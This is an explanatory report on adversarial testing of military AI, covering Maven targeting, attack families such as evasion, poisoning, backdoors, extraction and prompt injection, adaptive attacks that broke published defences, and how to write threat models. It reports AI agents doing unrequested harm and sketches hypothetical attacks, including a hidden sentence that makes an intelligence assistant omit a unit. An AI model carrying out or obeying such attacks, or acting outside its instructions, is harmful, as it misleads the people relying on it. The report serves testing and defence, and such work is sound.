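# Testing military AI against an intelligent opponent

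## What military AI does, how it can be attacked and how it is tested

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find objects in imagery, steer vehicles and weapons, sift intelligence, and draft plans. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a computer derives rules from examples, such as how to tell a tank from a truck, instead of having engineers write them. Adversarial testing is the branch of military testing in which people play the enemy. They study a system, look for ways to make it fail, and measure how often they succeed.

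An enemy can try to disrupt the camera, the data link, the display and the person watching it, as well as the AI recognition program itself. Testers call all of these together the system under test.

### Three uses

The best-documented example of image recognition for targeting is the US military's Maven Smart System, a software platform built mainly by Palantir that puts surveillance feeds, maps and targeting tools on one screen. Computer-vision programs search live satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box round each possible target. A person checks the label, compares the aircraft or weapons within reach, and can order the strike from the same screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this process and reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war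 in Iran. According to *Sensing the Threat* (2026), a report from the US policy group SCSP, computer vision has proved effective at spotting changes from a known baseline over a wide area and at keeping watch on particular objects.

Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a simple early exercise in late 2020, in which soldiers and marines used an algorithm and commercial satellite images to pick out an inflatable tank standing in the open. Labeling the inflatable a tank was correct in the exercise, but an enemy could exploit the same response by using inflatable tanks as decoys.

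In an autonomous drone or vehicle, the software's output can trigger a movement without a person checking it first. The machine chooses its next action using a rule called a policy, which engineers usually also have a computer learn. Northrop Grumman demonstrated its Lumberjack drone detecting targets autonomously through Maven in a recent exercise, Operation Lethal Eagle, DefenseScoop reported. Manufacturers are adding similar abilities to munitions. In April, Teledyne FLIR OEM (2026) announced an upgrade to its Prism SKR software, which recognises targets and manages the mission for guided weapons, including loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until they find a target to dive into).

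Maven later added language models, the technology behind chatbots. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS also described using language models to help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and work out courses of action, and to find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. For planning, the Army's V Corps expects AI to help its teams run scenarios and anticipate battlefield actions, according to *The Brain of the Battlefield*, published by DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service.

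Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book on Maven, says the platform could handle about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 with them. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she also describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. Operators' formal training may be short. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* reports that instructors are developing an eight-hour course for them. A test that leaves out such an operator and assumes human review always works as a safeguard will overstate how well the system performs.

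### From input to output

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In image recognition, the input is a picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and the output is a score for each category the designers chose, such as 0.91 for tank and 0.06 for truck. During training, a program runs the model on labelled examples, called training data, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. It repeats this process many times. Engineers then usually keep the parameters fixed and use the model on unlabelled pictures.

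Modern War Institute (2026) explains that such models can outdo people at finding patterns in large amounts of data, though not necessarily in accuracy, and that the thing to be found must have a definable signature. But training sets the parameters to capture whatever separated the tanks from everything else in those pictures, which may not be what makes something a tank. If most of the tanks stood on sand, the model may identify them by the colour of the ground.

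*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) notes that most recognition models learn only a decision boundary, a dividing line between categories. Every possible picture falls on one side of that line or the other, including pictures unlike anything in the training data. The model will therefore return a label for both a clean tank on a parade ground and a burnt-out hull in a snowdrift, and both labels may have high scores.

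According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, Maven models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, because they had to pick out people against dense jungle instead of pale, dusty earth. The algorithms also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, so nobody could fix these problems quickly.

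Engineers call a gap between training data and working conditions a distribution shift, which can be gradual. Dirt on a lens will cause one, and so will an update to a sensor's software, according to *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), from a National Academies study of Air Force testing. The usual remedy is to retrain on fresh data. Striveworks (2026), a vendor describing its own product, says it delivered retrained models within hours as sea states, vessels and sensors changed during a demonstration for the US Navy.

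A language model works by the same principle on different material. It scores every word fragment that could come next in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It can produce a fluent answer whether or not its training data contained the facts, and an invented grid reference looks exactly like a real one. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, though newer models may do better.

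### Accident, hacking and attacks through the model

If no yellow box appears over a real rocket launcher, the operator sees the same empty patch of screen whatever the cause. It may have snowed, and the training data contained no snow. An intruder may have broken into the server and deleted the detection. Or the launcher's crew may have covered it with a pattern designed to push the model's score below the threshold.

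People who write about the subject often group these causes of failure together, sometimes on purpose. The National Academies committee defined "AI corruption" to cover both deliberate and unintentional causes, from a server break-in to fog on a sensor. That definition suits a commander who only wants to know whether to trust the output, but it is too broad for planning a test, because each cause calls for different testers and a different repair. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for the US standards agency NIST, cover only adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of the model. They exclude design flaws that cause inaccuracy without an attacker, and they leave attacks on the surrounding computers to traditional cybersecurity.

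Better data fixes the problem with snow, and access control and a software patch fix the problem with the intruder. An attack through the model often has no equivalent of a patch, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in a primer for policymakers. Some of these attacks also need little or no access to the victim's network.

How much this last kind matters in practice is debatable. The National Academies committee thought that ordinary weaknesses in software and networks might well be the larger risk. It also found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems. But it added that an attack developed on a more accessible model may transfer to the protected one, and that an adversary can alter the scene in front of a sensor without touching the network. The committee's view and CSET's seem compatible,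 since good network security keeps an intruder away from the model's parameters but doesn't stop an adversary from altering the scene with a tarpaulin.

The categories can also combine. Breaking into an archive to relabel training images is an ordinary intrusion, but the damage comes later, through the model trained on them.

AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, add a complication because they may do harm that nobody asked for. US agencies issued guidance in October 2026 for organisations that train and evaluate agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies use the term "control incident" only for significant actions that no one instructed. Behaviour that an attacker induced counts as instructed, because the attacker directed it. By this reasoning, harm from an agent that strays from its task unprompted counts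 as accidental, even if the result looks like sabotage. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a similar split in its wider guidance on responding to incidents, with one part for cybersecurity and possibly a second for misuse and malfunction.

### The families of attack

The NIST taxonomy (March 2025 edition, still current in November 2026) sorts attacks by the type of AI, the stage at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs, or make it leak information. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, getting round the owner's restrictions on use. Five families of attack cover most of what a military tester will meet.

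Evasion means changing the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong output. Given a picture x and a model f, the attacker searches for the smallest change d such that f(x + d) gives the label the attacker wants. An attacker who has the model's parameters can use calculus to find which pixels to alter and in which direction. Without the parameters, the attacker can try variations and observe the outputs, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries. In a military setting, a crew could fix a computed, printed pattern (an adversarial patch) to a vehicle's roof to make a detector classify the vehicle as a shed.

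Attackers often do not need the optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images, techniques that a test programme limited to mathematically optimised attacks would have missed.

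Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker corrupts the data or the process from which the model learns. Some poisoning degrades the model's overall performance, which ordinary checks will usually reveal. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen inputs and is much harder to notice. In a hypothetical military case, an enemy knows that a navy retrains its models on patrol footage, so it sails disguised boats past the cameras for weeks, until the updated model treats them as fishing traffic. The real cases that NIST lists, including attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, also relied on continuous updating. Quick retraining helps a model adapt to changing weather, but it also gives an opponent an opportunity to poison the model.

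A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, together with a trigger that sets it off. Researchers demonstrated the first one in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels. The model learned to apply the false label to any picture containing the patch. In a hypothetical military case, a recognition model from a compromised supplier could identify armoured vehicles correctly but label any with a particular roof marking as civilian lorries. Testers who do not know the trigger have little chance of finding it by trial and error, and the National Academies committee called testing against all possible triggers intractable.

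Extraction of model information covers attempts to learn how a model works or what its training data contained. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact copying is impossible in general, but the attacker rarely needs an exact copy. For example, an enemy could recover a downed drone, show its camera thousands of images, record the responses and use them to train a surrogate model on which to practise evasion. Such theft is often a step towards another attack, so a tester who scores it only as a loss of secrets will underrate it.

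Prompt injection is an attack on language models. These models receive their instructions and source material as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in the material. In the indirect form, the attacker needs no direct access to the system and only has to place a document or web page where the model will read it. For example, an enemy could plant a file containing a hidden sentence that makes an AI intelligence assistant leave one unit out when it summarises the file.

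### How armed forces test

Developmental testing comes first, while engineers can still change the design. The contractor and the government programme office normally run it, and for a machine-learning component, a data scientist on the development team does much of the work. The basic method is to score the model on held-out data, examples that the engineers kept out of training.

The two most important scores for a detector are precision, the share of its detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real targets that it finds. If 100 tanks are present and the model draws 80 boxes, 60 of which contain tanks, its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. Raising one usually lowers the other. The National Academies committee suggests favouring precision for a system that directs weapons and recall for one that conducts surveillance. An enemy can use camouflage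 to lower recall and decoys to lower precision.

In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in conditions as close to real use as the testers can arrange. In the United States, test organisations separate from the developers run these tests, and a Pentagon office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees major programmes. A January 2023 directive made the director responsible for evaluating whether autonomous weapons had met testing standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". Operational tests can expose failures caused by weather, terrain, worn sensors and confused operators. They can also expose an attack that lowers performance below the required level during the trial, but not a backdoor that stays dormant throughout.

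Testers use red teams to play the enemy. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) cites a NIST definition in which a red team is a group authorized to imitate a potential adversary's attacks, and the blue team is the defenders. The glossary to the NIST taxonomy defines red teaming more loosely, as any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, whether or not an enemy would exploit them. The difference affects what a buyer gets, because a contractor who spent a week trying to make a language model produce embarrassing output can truthfully report having "red-teamed" it, even though nobody played an opposing army.

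Red teams usually come from specialist military units, government laboratories or hired firms, and they can work at either stage. The National Academies committee wanted a well-resourced red team involved from developmental testing onwards. Few teams were ready to do this when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, surveyed the field in March 2025. Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they had full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. DARPA's SABER programme set out to build a red team that could serve as an example, and its manager said that no well-developed capability existed for assessing battlefield AI already in use.

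The traditional sequence also assumes that the system does not change after it passes. Kane and Chaudhry point out that this holds for the narrow, single-task systems the Pentagon has fielded for years, but not for language models, which do many tasks and change constantly. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply leading models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If one of those models replaces another behind the same interface, the earlier red team will have tested a system that the operators no longer use.

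## Why an opponent who adapts is harder to test against than fixed disturbances

Retesting after each software update accounts for changes to the system, but the enemy also changes. An adaptive opponent can study the system that passed, including its defences, before choosing an attack. Testers set fixed disturbances in advance, such as fog, engine vibration, a dirty lens or a stored library of last year's attacks, and these do not respond to the system. A system can do very well against fixed disturbances and very badly against an adaptive opponent, and ordinary test statistics do not reveal this.

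### Three measures of loss

Suppose a detector f receives a picture x whose correct label is y. A loss function scores the detector's answer. The simplest one assigns 0 to a right answer and 1 to a wrong one, so the average loss is the failure rate.

Most testing estimates a detector's average loss, E[loss(f(x), y)], over pictures drawn from a fixed distribution D of terrain, weather and vehicles. Here f(x) is the detector's output for picture x, and y is the correct answer. The average doesn't cover situations missing from D. Rare failures also change it very little, so a detector that always fails in one unusual situation can still have an excellent score.

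A more cautious tester collects known attacks into a list, runs them all and reports the worst result, which is the maximum of E[loss(f(a(x)), y)] over every attack a on the list. This test leaves out any attack that isn't on the list. Developers who have the list can also improve the result by training the model on those attacks, without making the system much safer.

A test against an adaptive opponent should measure the worst loss that any attack within a given budget can cause, when the attacker chooses the attack after learning how f works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives a version for small changes to pixels: E[max loss(f(x + d), y)], where the maximum runs over every permitted change d. The formula differs only slightly from the plain average, but nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic system because there are far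 too many permitted changes to try. Each attack that a tester finds shows that the worst loss is at least that high, but showing that it is no higher takes a proof. Such proofs exist for some image models, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), they typically cover changes even smaller than those the eye would miss, so they offer little assurance against a change as large as a tarpaulin.

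This worst case also leaves out how likely any enemy is to use the budget, so it is not a forecast of losses in the field.

### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose testers draw 300 scenes at random and the detector gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives p = 0.00994, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.)

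The calculation is sound, but it only covers scenes sampled the same way as the 300, so it doesn't apply when an opponent picks the scene.

Suppose the detector has one flaw, a particular combination of netting, sun angle and vehicle heading that makes up 1 in 10,000 conditions. The chance that 300 random trials all miss it is 0.9999^300, or 97%. Testers would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. If the combination arises only by chance, the detector will fail about once in 10,000 encounters, which any sensible requirement would allow. But an enemy who discovers the combination can net every vehicle that way and move when the sun is right. The failure rate for those vehicles then approaches 100%, even though the testers correctly measured the average failure rate under random conditions.

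Running more random trials is a poor way to find such a flaw. An attacker looks at how close each attempt came and adjusts the next one to get closer, so a tester has to search in the same way.

### A game with two sensors

The value of a test also depends on who moves last. For example, an army might be able to watch a road with either an ordinary camera or a thermal one, while its enemy has two kinds of camouflage. The invented figures below give the chance that a vehicle stays hidden.

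| | Ordinary camera watching | Thermal camera watching |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage made for the ordinary camera | 90% | 20% |
| Camouflage made for the thermal camera | 20% | 90% |

The army has used ordinary cameras for years, so the enemy's camouflage nets are made to hide vehicles from them. The army buys thermal cameras, tests them against captured nets, and finds that vehicles stay hidden only 20% of the time. That result is accurate for those nets, but once the enemy notices the new cameras and changes nets, vehicles stay hidden 90% of the time.

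The army can do better by switching between cameras at random. If it uses the ordinary camera a share q of the time, the nets made for that camera hide a vehicle with probability 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q), and the thermal nets with probability 0.2q + 0.9(1 − q). The enemy will choose the nets with the higher probability, which is 69% at q = 0.7. The army can lower this to 55% at best, by using each camera half the time so that both kinds of net work equally well. If it always uses one camera, an enemy who responds well can hide a vehicle 90% of the time, which is 35 percentage points more. Game theorists call that gap exploitability, and researchers have found large gaps even in programs that play Go at a superhuman level.

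The 55% figure holds only if the enemy cannot tell which camera is on, the switching is unpredictable, and nobody invents a third net. Running both cameras at once looks better. A vehicle then has to escape both, so neither existing net can hide it more than 20% of the time, and if the two cameras fail independently the figure is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. But the enemy would then design a net to defeat both cameras, and the table doesn't include a success rate for that net.

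Measurements on layered software defences suggest that that kind of multiplication can mislead. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around a language model and attacked them separately and together. In every comparison precise enough to settle the matter, multiplying the separate measurements underestimated the attacker's actual success against the combined safeguards.

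Testing with old attacks can even rank two defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training language models to ignore hidden instructions. On one model, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 29.6% of the time against activation consistency training and 4.4% against the other method, so a buyer with only these results would probably have chosen the other method. When the researchers trained a separate attacker against each defended model, activation consistency training did better on four of the five models, although neither method protected one of those four.

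### How published image defences failed

Researchers in image recognition learned most of this between 2017 and 2020 by defeating each other's defences against adversarial examples, which are pictures slightly altered to evade a model. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published methods for detecting such pictures. The following year Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of a model's internals (white-box attackers). The team defeated six completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

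A standard attack follows the gradient, the direction of change that calculus gives, in many small steps. All seven defences spoiled the gradient. Some inserted a processing step with no usable slope, some added randomness, and some chained together so many computations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large. The attacks stalled, and the designers took this as evidence that the defences were strong. But pictures that could fool the models still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by substituting a smooth approximation for the processing step, averaging over the randomness, or rewriting the problem so that the long chain was no longer needed. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the accuracy of four of the defended models fell to between 0% and 9%.

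The defence that held up best was adversarial training, in which the model learns to classify fresh attacks generated against it throughout training. The model was therefore trained against an opponent that responded to it, and it kept 47% accuracy under the same limit on pixel changes. Adversarial training is still only a partial solution. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, it scales poorly to large models, gives little protection against kinds of attack not used in training, and lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

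When an attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attacker may be weak, and the result looks the same either way. Athalye and colleagues suggest some ways to tell. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence should do at least as well as one without it. Guided search should find any failure that random sampling finds. An attacker with no limit on how much to alter the picture should always succeed, because they can replace the whole picture. If a red team is free to disguise a tank completely and still can't fool the detector, it should check its own method for faults before concluding that the detector is strong.

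Designers responded to the criticism, and the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. That year, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported attacks that beat all thirteen of the defences it examined from the top conferences, although almost all the designers had run adaptive tests of their own. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without reworking it for the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the designers' own and used well-known tools, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen. The team chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so they were not a random sample, but it reported on every defence it had initially selected and did not leave out any that it failed to beat.

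Even careful testers can miss an attack that is close to ones they have tried. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes an example from model inversion, where an attacker reconstructs training data from a finished model. Earlier testers of one defence had tried changing the attack's loss function and raising its step size, but only separately. Doing both together exposed a weakness they had missed.

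*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by March 2025, more than thirty image defences had been published in peer-reviewed venues and later shown to be ineffective. Researchers have continued to break and replace defences since then. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that the leading defence against attackers who use repeated queries fails against adaptive tactics, and proposes a replacement.

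### The Attacker Moves Second

When attention shifted to language models, many researchers went back to testing against stored lists of attacks. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (March 2025) gave a first warning by designing a separate attack for each of eight defences and breaking all eight. A larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), tested twelve defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the owner's restrictions. Its team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

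The twelve defenses used four approaches. Three of them (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) add wording or markers to the input to keep the model on the user's task. Another three (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate models that screen text for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON set a check that the attacker supposedly does not know about. Data Sentinel, for instance, gives a model a secret phrase to repeat while it reads the suspect text, and treats failure to repeat it as evidence of tampering.

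The team used four kinds of attacker against these defences. The first followed gradients, as in the image work. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for attempts that came closer to succeeding. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most promising attempts, using up to 800 queries in each scenario. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. All four repeat the same cycle: propose an attack, score the result, keep the best attempts and revise them. The team chose the attackers that seemed most likely to work on each defence, so it didn't use all four on every defence.

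The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them. The rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with a stored set of attacks to 96% with theirs, and attacks on Circuit Breakers succeeded every time. Against RPO, the trained attacker succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, with a 71% attack success rate. Against MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time on one model when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% when the attacker had its description and code, so secrecy had reduced the success rate by about 19 points.

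The stored attack revealed little compared with the evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents. "Stored" means a single standard attack template, and "adaptive" means the share of scenarios the search broke within its 800 queries.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, stored | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
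| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The stored attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A tester who used only that attack would have given a perfect score to the undefended model and to every product protecting it. PIGuard performed better, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

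Some of the gap between the columns comes from persistence, because the stored template is one fixed attack, while the search could make many attempts. But the search did not need many when it succeeded. The median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. The figures also do not rank the twelve defences, because the team followed each designer's own test procedure and these differed.

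In 29 scenarios that both human contestants and the search software attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the software succeeded in 69%. That comparison favors the humans, because there were many of them and each could start afresh. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, and the other two did worse than the software.

Most individual attempts by humans failed, and some defences made success much rarer. In one scenario, MELON cut the share of submissions that worked against a version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4%. This helps if attackers are few and easily discouraged. But 500 independent tries at 0.4% each have an 87% chance of producing at least one success, which the attacker can then reuse.

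### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited computing power, a copy of the defence and instant feedback on every attempt. The obvious objection is that no enemy has these advantages, but they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. Cryptographers have long judged ciphers on the assumption that the enemy knows the design. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may rely, as ciphers do, on the amount of computation needed to break it, provided that amount is beyond current technology. A defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break in a day would not qualify.

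Other researchers think making attacks take more effort is a good aim. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, argue that it is often unrealistic to assume an attacker has full knowledge of a model behind a remote interface. An attacker with this black-box access can only send inputs and observe the answers. Their defence keeps the top answer correct but distorts the accompanying scores, so that an attacker guided by the scores searches in the wrong direction and needs more queries. This is useful to an operator who can limit queries or notice a flood of them.

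The complaint is stronger in a military setting than in most, because an enemy cannot submit 800 pictures to a targeting system and read off the scores. The 90% figure is therefore not the share of attacks that will succeed in a war. But the original near-zero figures are too low, because they came from an attacker who made no adjustment to the defence, and any competent enemy will do better than that. The true figure for a particular system lies somewhere between, depending on the threat model, which is the written statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

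### Attacks that do not carry over

A red team that is short of time may reuse attacks that worked on another system, but it learns little if they fail, because the system may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant hidden instructions for 13 leading models. They published 95 attacks that had beaten the Chinese model Qwen. None of these worked on the closed commercial models, although other attacks had beaten every one of those models. Some strategies transferred widely, working in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of model, so a red team can reasonably start with borrowed attacks but should not rely on them alone.

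The same defence can work well against one attack and fail against another. *AnchorRep* (2026) tests a defence against five attack methods. On the language model Mistral, it cut one attack's success rate from 76% to 2% but left another's unchanged at 58%. Alotaibi and Ahmed found something similar with a guard model, a classifier that screens prompts and replies. It let through 3% of attacks from an evolutionary search, but 19% from a second attacker that rewrote its prompts in a different style, even though that attacker had a thirtieth of the search budget. They conclude that a defence's strength is a property of the combination of defences, adversary and target. A claim that a system "resists 97% of attacks" therefore means very little unless it names the attacker.

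### Defences that held up in 2026

The most promising recent defences use an ordinary program to check each of the language model's actions against fixed rules, instead of trying to make the model recognise hidden instructions. A model that has been fooled still cannot take an action the rules forbid, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) independently tested a defence of this type called Progent. Progent reduced the success rate of stored attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attacker who knows the defence could fall back on the stored attacks and succeed 4.2% of the time, so the lower figure suggests that the adaptive attack was weak. The researchers warn that they used one hand-made template on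 a small model and did not try stronger, optimised attacks.

Two other reports support the same conclusion, with similar reservations. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence that tries to work out what caused each action an agent proposes. It held attackers to a success rate of 6.56% on one model and 9.84% on another, with 200 tries per scenario. Allowing more tries did not help the attackers, though it did against rival defences. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), no adaptive attacker managed to authorise a forbidden action, even with inside knowledge, but the trial covered 30 scenarios with a budget of 10. In both cases the people who proposed the defence also ran the attacks, as the designers of the thirteen image defences had done in 2020.

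Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defences, in which the model fixes its plan of action before it reads any untrusted material, because the study's attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences come closest to working of any in the study, but they only suit tasks whose steps can be planned in advance. An intelligence assistant often has to read one report to determine which to open next. Controlling the model's actions also does not guarantee a truthful summary, since leaving out an enemy unit breaks no rule about sending or deleting anything.

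### When to stop

Tests against weather can end after enough random trials, because the estimate settles and further trials change it very little. But in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the number of successful attacks on each of the 13 models kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that the supply of attacks was running out. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, and in 8.5% against the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the contestants knew more about each scenario than a real attacker normally would. The organisers plan to repeat the contest every quarter.

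In figures that Anthropic published for Opus 4.5, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, an automated attacker that adapted to the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had been an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. A tester who reported only the single-attempt rate would hide both the danger of repeated attempts and the system's resistance to them in some scenarios.

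The attackers' tools improve as well. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own. Five years later, the best AI agent that Carlini and colleagues tried broke 21% of a set of real image defences without human help. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new attack algorithms for language models, mostly by recombining and tuning old ones. The best earlier automated method had succeeded 82% of the time against the large version of MetaSecAlign, and the agents' method succeeded every time against the same version. *Claudini* argues that this sort of automated search should now be the minimum for testing any defence. If so, a test report would go out of date whenever a better agent appears.

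## Deciding which opponent to test against

No red team can try every attack, so testers have to decide which opponent's attacks to try. A patrol with a roll of tarpaulin and an intelligence service that has stolen the training data can both adapt their attacks, but a system that withstands the patrol may fail against the intelligence service. Testers record their choice in the threat model, which they should write before the attacks begin. Otherwise they may be tempted to define the opponent afterwards as one the system has already beaten.

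### What goes into a threat model

Testers should first specify the enemy's goal, because it determines what counts as a successful attack. An enemy hiding a rocket launcher needs the detector to miss it. An enemy setting out decoys needs false detections, and testers should measure the damage in wasted missiles or analysts' hours. If the goal is delay, a correct answer that arrives ten minutes late is a success for the enemy, even though it would not lower an accuracy score. If the goal is a strike on the wrong target, one success may be enough, so an average over many attempts is a poor guide.

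An enemy may also want to destroy trust in the system. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe intruders who slow down an AI system or flood it with false positives, and warn that this can erode users' confidence. After a few conspicuous failures, a unit might switch off a detector that is usually right.

Knowledge and access are easy to confuse, partly because researchers speak of white-box and black-box "access" when they mean knowledge. An opponent's knowledge can include the model's parameters, its architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers), its training data and its defences. Access is what the opponent can interact with, such as the ground under the flight path, the radio link or a captured unit. An opponent that has stolen the whole model may still be able to influence the camera only by painting a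 roof. Most real opponents have partial knowledge, so it helps to test at several levels of knowledge. DARPA planned to give the red team in its SABER programme different amounts of information to see how much difference they made, according to the agency's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

The budget includes money, skilled people, computing power and the number of tries. For a physical attack, it also includes weight and the crew's setup time. Time to adapt is a separate entry that covers preparation before the first attack and the delay between a failed attack and an improved one.

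The last entry is the enemy's willingness to reveal the attack. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues argue that an attack may work only once if the defender notices it, because engineers can easily retrain a model against a specific example. An enemy may therefore save its best attack for an important day. If troops have never seen a particular attack in the field, that is weak evidence that the enemy doesn't have it.

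### A threat model for an invented drone

Suppose an army is buying a small reconnaissance drone that watches roads with ordinary and thermal cameras. Its onboard detector draws boxes around vehicles and sends the pictures to an operator, who can call in artillery. The army expects to face a rocket artillery battalion, and its testers write the following.

| Entry | The opponent |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep a launcher hidden for the 20 minutes it needs to arrive, fire and leave |
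| Knowledge | Knows the cameras' resolution and the general type of detector, but has neither the parameters nor the training data |
| Access | Controls the ground around the launcher, can shine lasers at the drone, and has one captured drone that still works |
| Budget | Two engineers, $50,000, commercial AI tools, and up to 40 kg of material per launcher that the crew can put up in five minutes |
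| Time to adapt | Six weeks before first use, then one week after each failure |
| Willingness to reveal | Will use ordinary nets every day, but will save its best design for an offensive |
| Success | No correct box reaches the operator's screen during the 20 minutes |
| Left out | Intrusion into the army's network, which a separate cyber team will test |

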